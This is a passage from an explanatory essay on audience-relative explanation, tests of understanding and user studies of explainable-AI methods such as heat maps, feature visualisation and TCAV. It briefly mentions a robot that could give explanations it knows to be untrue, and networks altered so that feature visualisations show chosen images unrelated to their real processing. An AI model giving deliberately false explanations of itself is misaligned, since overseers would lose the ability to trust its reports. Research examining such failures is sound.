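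Removing parts of the model shows which ones mattered. Without the penalty for telling Bob what he already knows, the match fell to 0.51. It was 0.81 when Alice considered only Bob's current question and not what might puzzle him later, and still 0.86 when she made no inferences about Bob and just assumed that he knew of nothing unusual. These results are good evidence that people avoid stating the obvious, but much weaker evidence that they work out in detail what someone else believes. The study also measured only what people would choose to say, not whether a real listener would have understood it.

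The same group built a tool for programmers on this principle. In JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text, which surprises even experts. The tool looks for a misconception that would make the result surprising, then corrects it by explaining that JavaScript turns the lists into text before joining them.

### One answer for the doctor and another for the girl

We can use a simplified version of this score to compare the two answers about the brother. The truth is that his earlier illness protected him. Before hearing anything, the doctor gives this a probability of 0.5 and the girl gives it 0.1. "He had it last year" raises the doctor's probability to 0.95 but leaves the girl's at 0.1, because she sees no connection. If the father adds "and having it once protects you", both end up at 0.95. (The remaining 0.05 allows for the possibility that no germs reached him,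 so he never needed the protection.)

The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the listener finally assigns to the truth, minus 0.1 for each clause. The logarithm is 0 when she is certain of the truth, and becomes more negative as her probability approaches 0.

| Answer | Doctor's final probability | Doctor's score | Girl's final probability | Girl's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
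| "He had it last year" | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.1 | −2.40 |
| "He had it last year, and having it once protects you" | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

The short answer is best for the doctor, and the long one is best for the girl. For her, the short answer is slightly worse than no answer, because she has to listen to a clause that tells her nothing useful.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The second clause gains the doctor nothing, so any penalty for adding a clause makes it a bad choice for her. It gains the girl 2.25, so it would be worth including for her even if the penalty per clause were twenty times as large. The same explanations also score highest if we use the probability itself, as Chandra and colleagues do, instead of its logarithm.

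### What the listener can do and how she will feel

So far, we have judged answers by whether they leave the listener with accurate beliefs, but equally informative answers can differ in how useful they are. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* gives the example of a house with a thatched roof that burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, asks why. His own roof is also thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He thinks it equally likely that thatch alone causes fires, that drought alone does, that it takes both, or that either is enough. In fact, it takes both.

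"Because the roof was thatched" and "Because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities. But only the first rules out the possibility that thatch is harmless, so it gives Bob a stronger reason to replace his roof. (If he were perfectly rational, he would replace it after either answer, given the costs in the example. The difference matters if he sometimes misjudges.) The proposed measure of how good an explanation is reflects this:

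goodness = how well the listener can expect to do after hearing it − how well he could expect to do without it.

This also suggests a simpler reading of the road death that the physician, barrister, carriage-builder and town planner all explain differently. Van Fraassen thought each had a different relation of relevance in mind. On the newer account, they all describe parts of the same network of causes, and each picks the part their usual listeners can act on. If a court asked a physician who had seen the crash whether the driver was distracted, she should talk about the driver rather than about haemorrhage.

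In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) tested a similar model on people by varying the listener's goals and available actions. Across 12 conditions, the model accurately predicted that people prefer explanations that tell the listener the best thing to change.

An explainer may also care about how the listener will feel. In an experiment from *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025), participants played a doctor whose dying patient asks what caused the disease. The cause could be a virus, heavy drinking in the patient's youth, or both. Some patients were at peace with their past, while others often wondered whether drinking had been the greatest mistake of their lives. The researchers recruited 125 people, 25 of whom failed a comprehension quiz.

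About half of the participants said they took the patient's temperament into account. These tactful participants told patients about both factors 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the other, candid participants. If an insecure patient had both drunk heavily and caught the virus, the tactful participants tended to mention only the virus. A model that included the patient's regret matched their choices better than one that left it out (r² of 0.84 compared with 0.58). Including regret made no difference to the match for the candid participants.

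The girl's father has a similar choice if she caught the illness by sharing her friend's cup. He might leave the cup out of his explanation today because she already suspects that she did something wrong. But her feelings don't change how she caught it, and if she is going to share cups again next week, she needs to know.

### Relative but not arbitrary

These models show that an explanation can depend on its audience without being a matter of opinion. Once we specify what the girl believes, anyone can check whether an answer explains her brother's health to her. Even a statistician who finds the short answer clear should agree that it doesn't explain his health to her.

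Nonsense can still count as an explanation under an exact definition. In the family who believe that illness is a punishment for rudeness, suppose an aunt didn't know that the girl had been rude. Hearing about it makes the girl's illness less surprising to her, so by Gärdenfors's definition it explains the illness to her. Halpern and Pearl's four conditions don't rule this out either if the aunt considers only situations in which rudeness makes children ill.

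Halpern and Pearl mention two optional requirements: the facts cited must be true, and the listener must consider the actual situation possible. The first doesn't exclude rudeness as an explanation, because the girl really was rude. The second does, because the aunt has ruled out the actual situation, in which rudeness doesn't cause illness. If we add both requirements and also require the causal information to be true, condition 2 guarantees that whatever explains an outcome to someone was a cause of it. The listener's knowledge then affects only which of the real causes she needs to hear about.

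*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* makes a similar division in answering Kitcher and Salmon's charge that, on van Fraassen's theory, anything could explain anything. An answer beginning with "because" has to report a cause, or something similar on which the outcome depends. How good the explanation is then depends on the listener's needs. The position of the planets therefore can't explain a death, however interested in astrology the listener is.

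Hempel could accept these models as accounts of explaining something *to* someone, since they don't show that all explanation is of this kind.

An explanation suited to the listener's beliefs must still be true, because a false one can remove her puzzlement just as well. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot could give explanations it knows to be untrue if its corrections didn't have to agree with its own model.

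### When the explainer doesn't know the listener

In the calculation for the doctor and the girl, their beliefs were given. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise assume that the robot has the person's model, though they say that in practice the robot would have to learn it. Alice doesn't know what Bob believes, but unlike the girl's father, she has a short list of possibilities to choose from, one for each of the 16 combinations of four unusual circumstances.

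An explainer who is unsure what the reader knows can average the scores over the possible readers. Suppose the school nurse is answering a written question about the brother and can't tell whether the reader is like the doctor or like the girl. With the scores above, she should give the long answer unless she is at least 96% sure that the reader is like the doctor, because including an unnecessary clause lowers the score far less than leaving a reader unable to understand. If telling people what they already know takes off an extra point, as it might if they find it insulting, the threshold falls to about 66%.

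The models also assume that listeners reason well. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that a person with the right model can find the best plan as well as the machine can. But as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, someone can know the rules of chess and still not see why an expert gave up her queen. They need someone to point out the checkmate several moves ahead, even though they have no false belief to correct. Hempel's questioner who already had all the relevant facts and laws was in the same position.

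Even when an answer contains new information, people may not change their beliefs as the models predict. Gigerenzer's problems about wands and hats required people to change their beliefs in this way, and even adults rarely solve such problems when they are stated in percentages. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tool that showed how strongly each piece of evidence supported a model's prediction. Most used it successfully, but some had trouble with the idea of prior probability, or how probable each outcome was before the evidence came in.

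The girl in the example reasons imperfectly. "He had it last year" rules out situation B, so it should have made her slightly more confident that the earlier illness protected him, but her probability stayed at 0.1. Her probability of 0.95 after the long answer is only an assumption. To find out whether she has understood, her father would have to ask her something new, such as whether her brother would probably fall ill if he sat beside the same friend tomorrow.

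## Testing whether people understand or only feel that they do

Suppose the father gives his daughter the longer answer, about germs and her brother's earlier illness, and asks whether she understands. If she says yes, he learns that she is satisfied, but she may only mean that the answer sounded like something adults say about illness.

So he asks whether her brother could still catch it. She says no, which is probably right. But a girl who had decided that boys don't catch this illness would also say no. To tell the two ideas apart, he can ask whether a boy cousin who has never had it could catch it, and whether she could catch it next month. If she has understood, she should say that her cousin could and that she probably couldn't. Someone guessing yes or no each time would get all three right only one time in eight.

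### How well people think they understand

Adults often think they understand something when they don't. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used to show this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

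People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. When people lower their rating of how well they understand a zipper after trying to explain it, the usual interpretation is that they have discovered what they don't know about zippers, but the drop may partly reflect a general loss of confidence. Its size is therefore a poor measure of what someone doesn't know about zippers, and their answer to the question about the mechanism is better evidence.

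People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The girl's father knows that having this illness once protects people, which is enough for him to decide where his son can sit, but he might find that he couldn't explain how it protects them if his daughter asked.

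Learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will increase as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

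### What understanding lets a person do

The father's gap matters only if he needs to do something that requires the missing mechanism. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, build on this idea, describing a person's understanding of an AI system by what it enables that person to do. They group these abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April:

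- Recognising: the hiring manager can see that "10" means April is in tenth place.
- Assessing: April can judge whether her ranking is inadequate or unfair.
- Predicting: a careers consultant can anticipate how the system will rank her.
- Intervening: April can change her application to get a better ranking, or a developer can change the system.
- Explaining: someone can say what caused the ranking, or how the system's parts produce it.
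- Designing: a developer can specify a system that meets given requirements, including its parts and how they work together.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but not always. Someone may be able to explain how a system works without knowing enough about medicine or hiring to assess its output. Not everybody needs all six abilities. An auditor checking whether the system is fair has to assess its past behaviour and predict its future behaviour, while April may just want to know what to change before she applies again. The girl needs to predict who else could catch her illness, and perhaps to avoid passing it on, but she doesn't need to design a vaccine.

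Speith and colleagues consider the objection that a person's abilities may not match their understanding. A person may understand something but lack the words to explain it, which is a particular risk with a seven-year-old. Someone else may repeat an explanation without grasping it, or predict correctly by luck. They reply that parroting is not explaining, and that researchers can detect it by asking people to reformulate the explanation or predict a range of cases. They also say that they aim to give an account of understanding that is useful for AI research, not to define what understanding is. Such an account seems enough for testing, as long as nobody treats one failed test as proof that a person understood nothing.

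### What each test can show

Researchers have five main ways to test whether an explanation worked.

| Test | For the girl | For a model that decides on loans |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a new case | Could your cousin catch it? | Will the model approve this applicant? |
| Say what change would alter the outcome | What would have kept you well? | What would have got her the loan? |
| Spot an error | Your aunt says you fell ill because you were rude. Is she right? | Which of these decisions is a mistake? |
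| Rely on advice only when it is right | Whose advice about germs should you follow? | When should you overrule the model? |
| Rate the explanation | Did that make sense? | How clear was this, from 1 to 7? |

A person who predicts correctly can go beyond the cases in the explanation but may not have the right reason, as the theory about boys shows. People can also learn to predict a system just by watching it long enough.

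Asking people what would change the outcome is a better test of whether they know which factors matter. The test is weak if the explanation already gave the answer, because someone who says "a higher income" may only be repeating what they just read. The question therefore has to be about a different applicant or a different change.

Spotting errors requires people to disagree with the system, which is useful wherever they are supposed to supervise it. But they may spot errors from general knowledge, without knowing anything about how the system works. For example, anyone can see that a system is wrong if it labels a photograph of a person as a teapot.

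Counting only how often people follow a model's advice is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them. Anna always follows it and gets 80 right. Ben rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 10 of the 80 right ones, so he gets 85 right. Anna would still score higher on that measure, because she followed the advice 100 times and Ben followed it 75 times. Ben's result might also come from his own knowledge of the cases rather than from the explanation, so researchers need to compare him with people who saw the same advice without an explanation.

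Averages can hide a similar problem in other tests. In the heatmap study by Labarta and colleagues, participants on average gave a positive answer 70% of the time when it was correct and 67% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished the two kinds of case.

Ratings measure satisfaction. Speith and colleagues would rule them out as a measure of understanding, because they can't distinguish a feeling of understanding from the abilities that should go with it. Researchers still use them, and *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by language models affect "perceived understanding" and "perceived trust". Ratings are useful because people will probably stop reading an explanation they find hopeless, and because comparing ratings with test scores identifies people who wrongly think they understand, which neither measure can do alone.

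### Experts and lay people

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence on whether technical training makes people harder to fool. It compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava.

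Three robots took exactly the same actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in words, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced what it was doing, such as "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. It always chose the action with the highest number, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Participants watched each robot succeed and fail, then ranked the robots on several qualities and explained their rankings.

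Both groups generally liked the robot that gave reasons best. They differed about the other two:

- The AI students found the numbers less understandable than the plain announcements, yet ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. They had about equal confidence in the two robots.
- The people without AI training had more confidence in the robot that made plain announcements, but showed no clear preference among the three on intelligence.
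- Overall, the odds of ranking the numbers higher were about 2.15 times as great for an AI student as for someone without AI training.

Some people in both groups trusted numbers they couldn't interpret, but for different reasons. One person without AI training wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." The students tended to see the numbers as evidence of an algorithm that they could analyse if they had to. One thought the robot "clearly had an algorithm that worked", but admitted having no idea what it would do next.

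The students had a point, because with labels the numbers would let someone predict the robot's next move. A small minority worked out that the robot took the action with the highest value. But the numbers didn't explain why one action was better than another, and most students credited the robot for information they hadn't extracted. The study measured preferences and reasons, not performance, so it can't show which group would have predicted the robots better.

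Data scientists should have an advantage, since checking models is part of their job. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two widely used tools for explaining such models. Both tools chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributed to the predictions. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, so the predictions rose sharply at 38.

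Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age. One of the other seven wrote that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that the data used three different labels for federal employees. Even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

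In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to use the model. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. Some invented reasons for what they saw. One, who had the correct charts, approved of the model's treatment of widowed people because they might have inherited money. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) suggest that people usually aren't inclined to look for the accurate explanation once they have a plausible one.

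More experienced data scientists were somewhat less inclined to approve the model when its explanations were nonsense. But experience offers limited protection, and psychologists have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that lay people's understanding is coarse and full of gaps and that they overrate it, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the illusion.

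Heck (2026) replies in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists can become aware of this by trying to prove their explanations wrong. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. Like the father's questions about the cousin, these methods commit a person to an answer that could turn out to be wrong. Training gives people more ways to check an explanation, but it probably protects them only when they use them. It can also make an unchecked explanation feel familiar.

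### Predicting a model and missing its mistakes

A simpler model is one possible remedy for the trouble experts have with complicated charts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 lay people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

Some participants saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see how the model calculated the price (the researchers called this a "clear" model), and others could not. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models predicted the same price for it, so only the presentation differed.

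In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two were unusual; one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model got the prices of these two badly wrong.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. People who saw a clear model were also worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who couldn't see how it worked. The results were the same in the second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

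The last two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model no longer did worse on the unusual apartments. In the fourth, they did worse again unless a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of a clear model may have overwhelmed people, so that they didn't notice how unusual the apartment was. In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear eight-feature model, which put the most information on the screen, also gave the least accurate estimates, though the researchers made that comparison only afterwards.

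A short warning, or making an estimate before seeing the model, was enough to remove the harm, so the results don't show that hiding a model's workings makes people safer. They do show that success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. Someone who has memorized a price formula can predict the model's exact price for the tiny apartment and still not wonder whether anyone would pay that much.

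### Explanations that AI judges preferred

Language models can now write an explanation of almost anything, and can also grade explanations far more cheaply than a study with people. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether such explanations teach people a strategy they can use in new situations. "Ultra strong" here means that a machine's explanations improve people's performance more than learning from examples alone. In symbols, the effect of the explanations is

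E = τₑₓ − τₕ,

where τₑₓ is the average performance of people who got the machine's explanations, and τₕ is that of people who learned by themselves. The explanations help if E is reliably above zero.

The task was to find one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the remaining suspects in half. If a test separates a fraction p of the suspects from the rest, the information it can be expected to give, in bits, is

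H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight suspects, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates one suspect from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits. Participants scored more for choosing more informative tests.

Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 144 people. Forty learned by themselves, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. All got feedback while practising. They then worked on new circuits and two problems with the same structure: finding a blockage in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

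The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three. Yet language models had rated the machine-written explanations above both simpler machine-written ones and the hand-crafted templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. The higher-rated explanations were well structured but long, and Ai and colleagues suspect that following them took more effort than working out the task.

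The short expert explanations did seem to help some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first problem, those who read the explanations outperformed those who learned alone by about one standard deviation on circuits. This exploratory analysis sorted people by a single problem, so the result needs repeating. The language models tested, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may teach better. But a developer who wants to claim that newer models teach better should measure what people learn, because high marks from AI judges did not indicate learning in this study.

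### Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

All these studies had to choose a task, and that choice affects what they can find. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that researchers should specify the task as a decision problem. They need to state what might be true, what information the person gets, what actions she can take, and how many points each action earns in each case. They also need to know how often each piece of information occurs with each possible truth. They can then calculate the best possible result with and without the information.

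We can do this for the 100 children who sat beside a sick classmate. Before anyone falls ill, the school nurse knows that 30 of them will. She may also learn which 40 have had the illness before, none of whom will catch it, while half of the other 60 will. Consider three tasks:

- She guesses which children will fall ill, and gets a point for each child she is right about.
- She decides who should stay at home. Each healthy child kept at home costs 1 point, and each ill child who comes to school costs 3.
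- She states each child's probability of falling ill. Her error is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for ill and 0 for well.

| Best possible result | Knowing only the 30% rate | Also knowing who has had it before |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses (higher is better) | 70 | 70 |
| Cost of decisions (lower is better) | 70 | 30 |
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.15 |

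Knowing about earlier illnesses doesn't help the nurse with the first task. If she knows only the rate, she should guess that everyone will stay well, and she gets 70 right. With the records, she gets the 40 right but can do no better than chance on the other 60, so her total is still 70. In the second task, the same records save 40 points, because she can send the 40 to school and keep only the 60 at home.

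Hullman complains that studies often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse their answers with another. Suppose the nurse uses the records to make the best possible decisions about who stays at home, and a researcher then counts how many children she classified correctly. She gets 70 right, the same number as if she had ignored the records and kept nobody at home. The researcher might conclude that the records didn't help her.

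Hullman also points out that most explanations of an AI model are calculated from the model and its inputs. A perfect reasoner who already had the inputs, and knew how they relate to the outcome, would learn nothing from such an explanation. It can only help real people get closer to the best result the information allows. A table, a drawing and a sentence about earlier illnesses could differ greatly in how much they help the nurse, but none could get her above 70 correct guesses. Researchers should therefore check that a task leaves room for improvement before they use it to compare explanations.

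This standard is clearly better than asking people whether they liked an explanation, but somebody still has to choose the decision and the points, as Hullman accepts. A parent who loses a day's pay when a healthy child stays at home might reject the 3-to-1 ratio. A good decision also doesn't require understanding, since the nurse would do just as well with a list of 60 names and no idea why they were on it. Asking for the nurse's beliefs as well as her decisions, as Hullman recommends, would help show whether she had got the relevant information. To find out whether she understood it, we could ask her about a child who isn't on the list.

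Some people want an explanation when they have no decision to make. The girl can't undo her illness, and a refused loan applicant may be owed the real reason even if she never applies again. We can still test whether they have accurate beliefs and can apply them, but we shouldn't judge the explanation by whether it improves their decisions.

### Testing adults in place of children, patients or judges

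None of the studies of AI systems described above set out to test children, patients or judges. Most used students, data scientists or paid online volunteers, who are much easier to recruit. Whether they can stand in for another audience depends on the audience and on the test's result.

A seven-year-old almost certainly can't follow an explanation that adult volunteers can't, but their understanding it is little evidence that she will. Adults are also unreliable at predicting what children will understand. Young children's ratings are even less useful than adults', because six-year-olds often accept circular answers.

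When an explanation is meant for judges or doctors, a volunteer's failure to understand it is less informative, because professional knowledge may supply what the volunteer lacked. A volunteer's success isn't conclusive either, because training can give people new reasons to trust something they can't interpret, as it did for the AI students, and a doctor may read her own theory into a chart.

Patients differ from volunteers mainly in what is at stake. *Sensible AI* gives the example of a system that shows which symptoms led to a diagnosis. Showing those symptoms doesn't explain to a patient why she doesn't have the disease she has been reading about online and is frightened of. A volunteer playing the patient wouldn't have that fear and might find the explanation complete.

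Testing an explanation on volunteers is still an easy way to find out that it is bad. The father could try his on a neighbour and rewrite it if she can't tell him whether the cousin could catch the illness. Even if she answers correctly, he still has to ask his daughter the same question.

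## Pictures and named concepts taken from AI models

Suppose a clinic photographs the girl's throat, and an AI model labels the photograph "infected". The model calculates the label through a very long series of additions and multiplications on the pixel values, and nobody can read a reason directly from these. Researchers have found several ways to turn part of the calculation into something people can look at or name. They can colour the areas of the photograph that affected the label, or generate an image that strongly activates one part of the model. They can also measure whether a familiar concept, such as redness, pushes the model towards a label.

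Viewers need some knowledge to understand each of these methods, and newcomers can easily misread all of them, even though pictures look as if they need no expertise.

### Heat maps

To make a simple heat map of the girl's photograph, a researcher would:

1. run the photograph through the model and note the score for "infected";
2. calculate, for each pixel, how much that score would change if the pixel changed very slightly;
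3. keep the size of each change and ignore its direction;
4. colour the pixels with the largest values red and those with the smallest values blue.

If S is the score and xᵢ is the value of pixel i, the map shows |∂S/∂xᵢ|. Other methods colour larger regions or divide the score among the pixels, but their results look much the same to a viewer.

To read the map, the father has to know that the colours describe the model's score and not his daughter's throat. A red patch over her left tonsil shows only that the score is sensitive to that part of the photograph, but he might well conclude that the tonsil is inflamed or infected.

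It also can't show him why that part matters. Let r be the redness of the tonsil, from 0 to 1. One model might calculate its score as 2r, so that redder tonsils count as more infected, and another as 2(1 − r), so that paler ones do. Both scores change at a rate of 2 but in opposite directions, and the heat maps are identical because they leave out the direction. A map that included it would distinguish the two models, but it wouldn't show whether the first had learned to recognize inflammation or the light of a warmer lamp that the sick children happened to sit under in the photographs it learned from.

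The map doesn't provide a contrast either. If the model has only two labels and their probabilities add up to 1, any change that raises the probability of "infected" lowers the probability of "healthy" by the same amount. The same kind of map for "healthy" would therefore be identical, so the father could be shown one image as the reason for either label.

Some heat maps barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image models, the numbers learned in training, with random ones. They worked one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and redrew the heat maps as they went. A model with random weights can't recognise anything, so an explanation of its output ought to change drastically. Maps made from simple gradients, as in the four steps above, did change. Maps from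 guided backpropagation, a popular method, looked much the same even after many of the layers were random.

Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back from the output to the pixels, which leaves mostly the outlines in the image. A viewer who recognises a bird in those outlines thinks the model recognised it too, but a program that only traces edges could have drawn nearly the same picture.

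Even heat maps that depend on the model can be hard to use. In the study by Labarta and colleagues, participants were right only about half the time. Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, reported a similar result from an experiment in which they knew the right answer. They trained models on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. Some models learned from captions that were often wrong and others from reliable ones, so the models differed in how much they relied on the caption. The researchers could check this by removing the captions. People who saw heat maps judged whether the caption or the rest of the picture mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

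### Images built to activate one unit

Feature visualisation starts from a part of the model instead of from a photograph. The image models in most of these studies are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small calculation at every position in an image. The grid of results from one such calculation is called a feature map, and the results are high wherever the image contains whatever that calculation responds to. To find out what that is, researchers begin with random noise, calculate which small changes to the pixels would raise the average of the grid, make those changes, and repeat the process many times. In symbols, they look for the image x that maximises

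a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without the penalty, the images tend to look like noise. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) points out that people design these constraints, so it is fair to ask how far the attractive results represent the model. A viewer has to know that the image is artificial and extreme. Newcomers may think it is a memory of something the model saw in training, or a typical example of what the unit responds to. Because the method searches only for the maximum response, the image may also leave out quite different things that the unit responds to fairly strongly.

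Borowski and her co-workers tested whether these images help people, using Inception V1, a network that researchers have studied this way for years. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature map on one side of the screen and images that activated it very weakly on the other. They had to choose which of two new photographs in the middle would also activate the feature map strongly. Sometimes the reference images came from feature visualisation, and sometimes they were ordinary photographs that activated the feature map very strongly or very weakly.

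In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic images from feature visualisation, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had no reference images. But with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they got 92% right. They were also more confident with the photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

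One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly need explanations of how models treat ordinary images. That seems right, although someone who wants to know how a model might fail on very strange images could learn more from synthetic ones.

The second experiment compared lay people with experts, meaning people who knew about feature visualisation or at least about convolutional networks. The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference, though with only 23 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. Still, it makes sense that expertise didn't help much, because the task is to match patterns, and people can do that without knowing what a feature map is. For the same reason, a lay person's high score doesn't show that she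 knows what the feature map contributes to the model's output.

The number of examples mattered more. Participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, but scores fell to 73% and about 64% when they saw only one strongly activating image. Three participants said the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. Those images supply a contrast. Someone who sees nine striped animals might think the feature is "animal" until she also sees nine animals without stripes.

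Participants disagreed widely about whether the synthetic images made intuitive sense, and a few found them exhausting. Four said their gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and couldn't say how the participants had done it. A person can evidently predict a unit's response without having a name for what it responds to.

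These experiments all used photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation, which makes the task as easy as possible. Roland Zimmermann, Judy Borowski and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered part of a photograph in two different places and asked people which version would activate the unit more. People got about 60% right with no reference images and about two thirds right with them. Using synthetic rather than natural references made little difference. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses on nine models. None of the newer models was easier for people to interpret than Inception V1, which was then almost a decade old.

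Feature visualisation has a problem similar to the random-weights problem. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualisation produced whatever images the researchers chose. These images were unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary photographs, and nobody could have discovered this by studying the images more carefully.

### Testing for an idea people already have

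The caption experiment comes from the paper in which Kim and her co-workers introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It begins with a human idea and asks whether the idea affects a particular output, for example whether stripes make a model more likely to label a picture "zebra":

1. Collect pictures that show stripes, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run them all through the model and record the activations in one layer. Each picture gives a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space.
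3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector v.
4. For each of many zebra pictures, calculate whether moving the activations slightly in the direction v would raise the "zebra" score.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

Step 4 takes the gradient g, which records how the score changes with each activation, and multiplies it by the concept vector. Suppose the layer had only two numbers, with v = (0.8, 0.6) and g = (2, −1). Then

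g · v = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0,

which is positive, so more "stripes" would raise the score for this picture. If that is true of 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

A score of 0.9 means that the effect of stripes is positive for 90% of the pictures, though a newcomer will probably take it to mean that stripes account for 90% of the decision. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a picture with g · v = 0.001 counts as much as the one above. A direction based on two sets of random pictures can also get a high score by chance, so the researchers repeat the procedure with different random sets and reject a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from those of meaningless directions.

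The reader also needs to know which pictures defined the concept. If every striped picture shows an animal on grass, the direction may partly represent animals or grass, even if the researcher labels it "stripes". At the girl's clinic, pictures of other sick children used to define "redness" would probably also show swelling, so the direction might partly represent swelling.

TCAV can be very useful to someone who already understands the concepts it tests. Kim and her co-workers applied it to a model that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that, for the mild grade, the model gave weight to a kind of bleeding that doctors associate with the moderate grade. A specialist said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight. A heat map could have marked the same spots, but it wouldn't have named the sign.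 A patient who had never heard of the sign would have gained little from either explanation.

### Who decides that a neuron is understandable?

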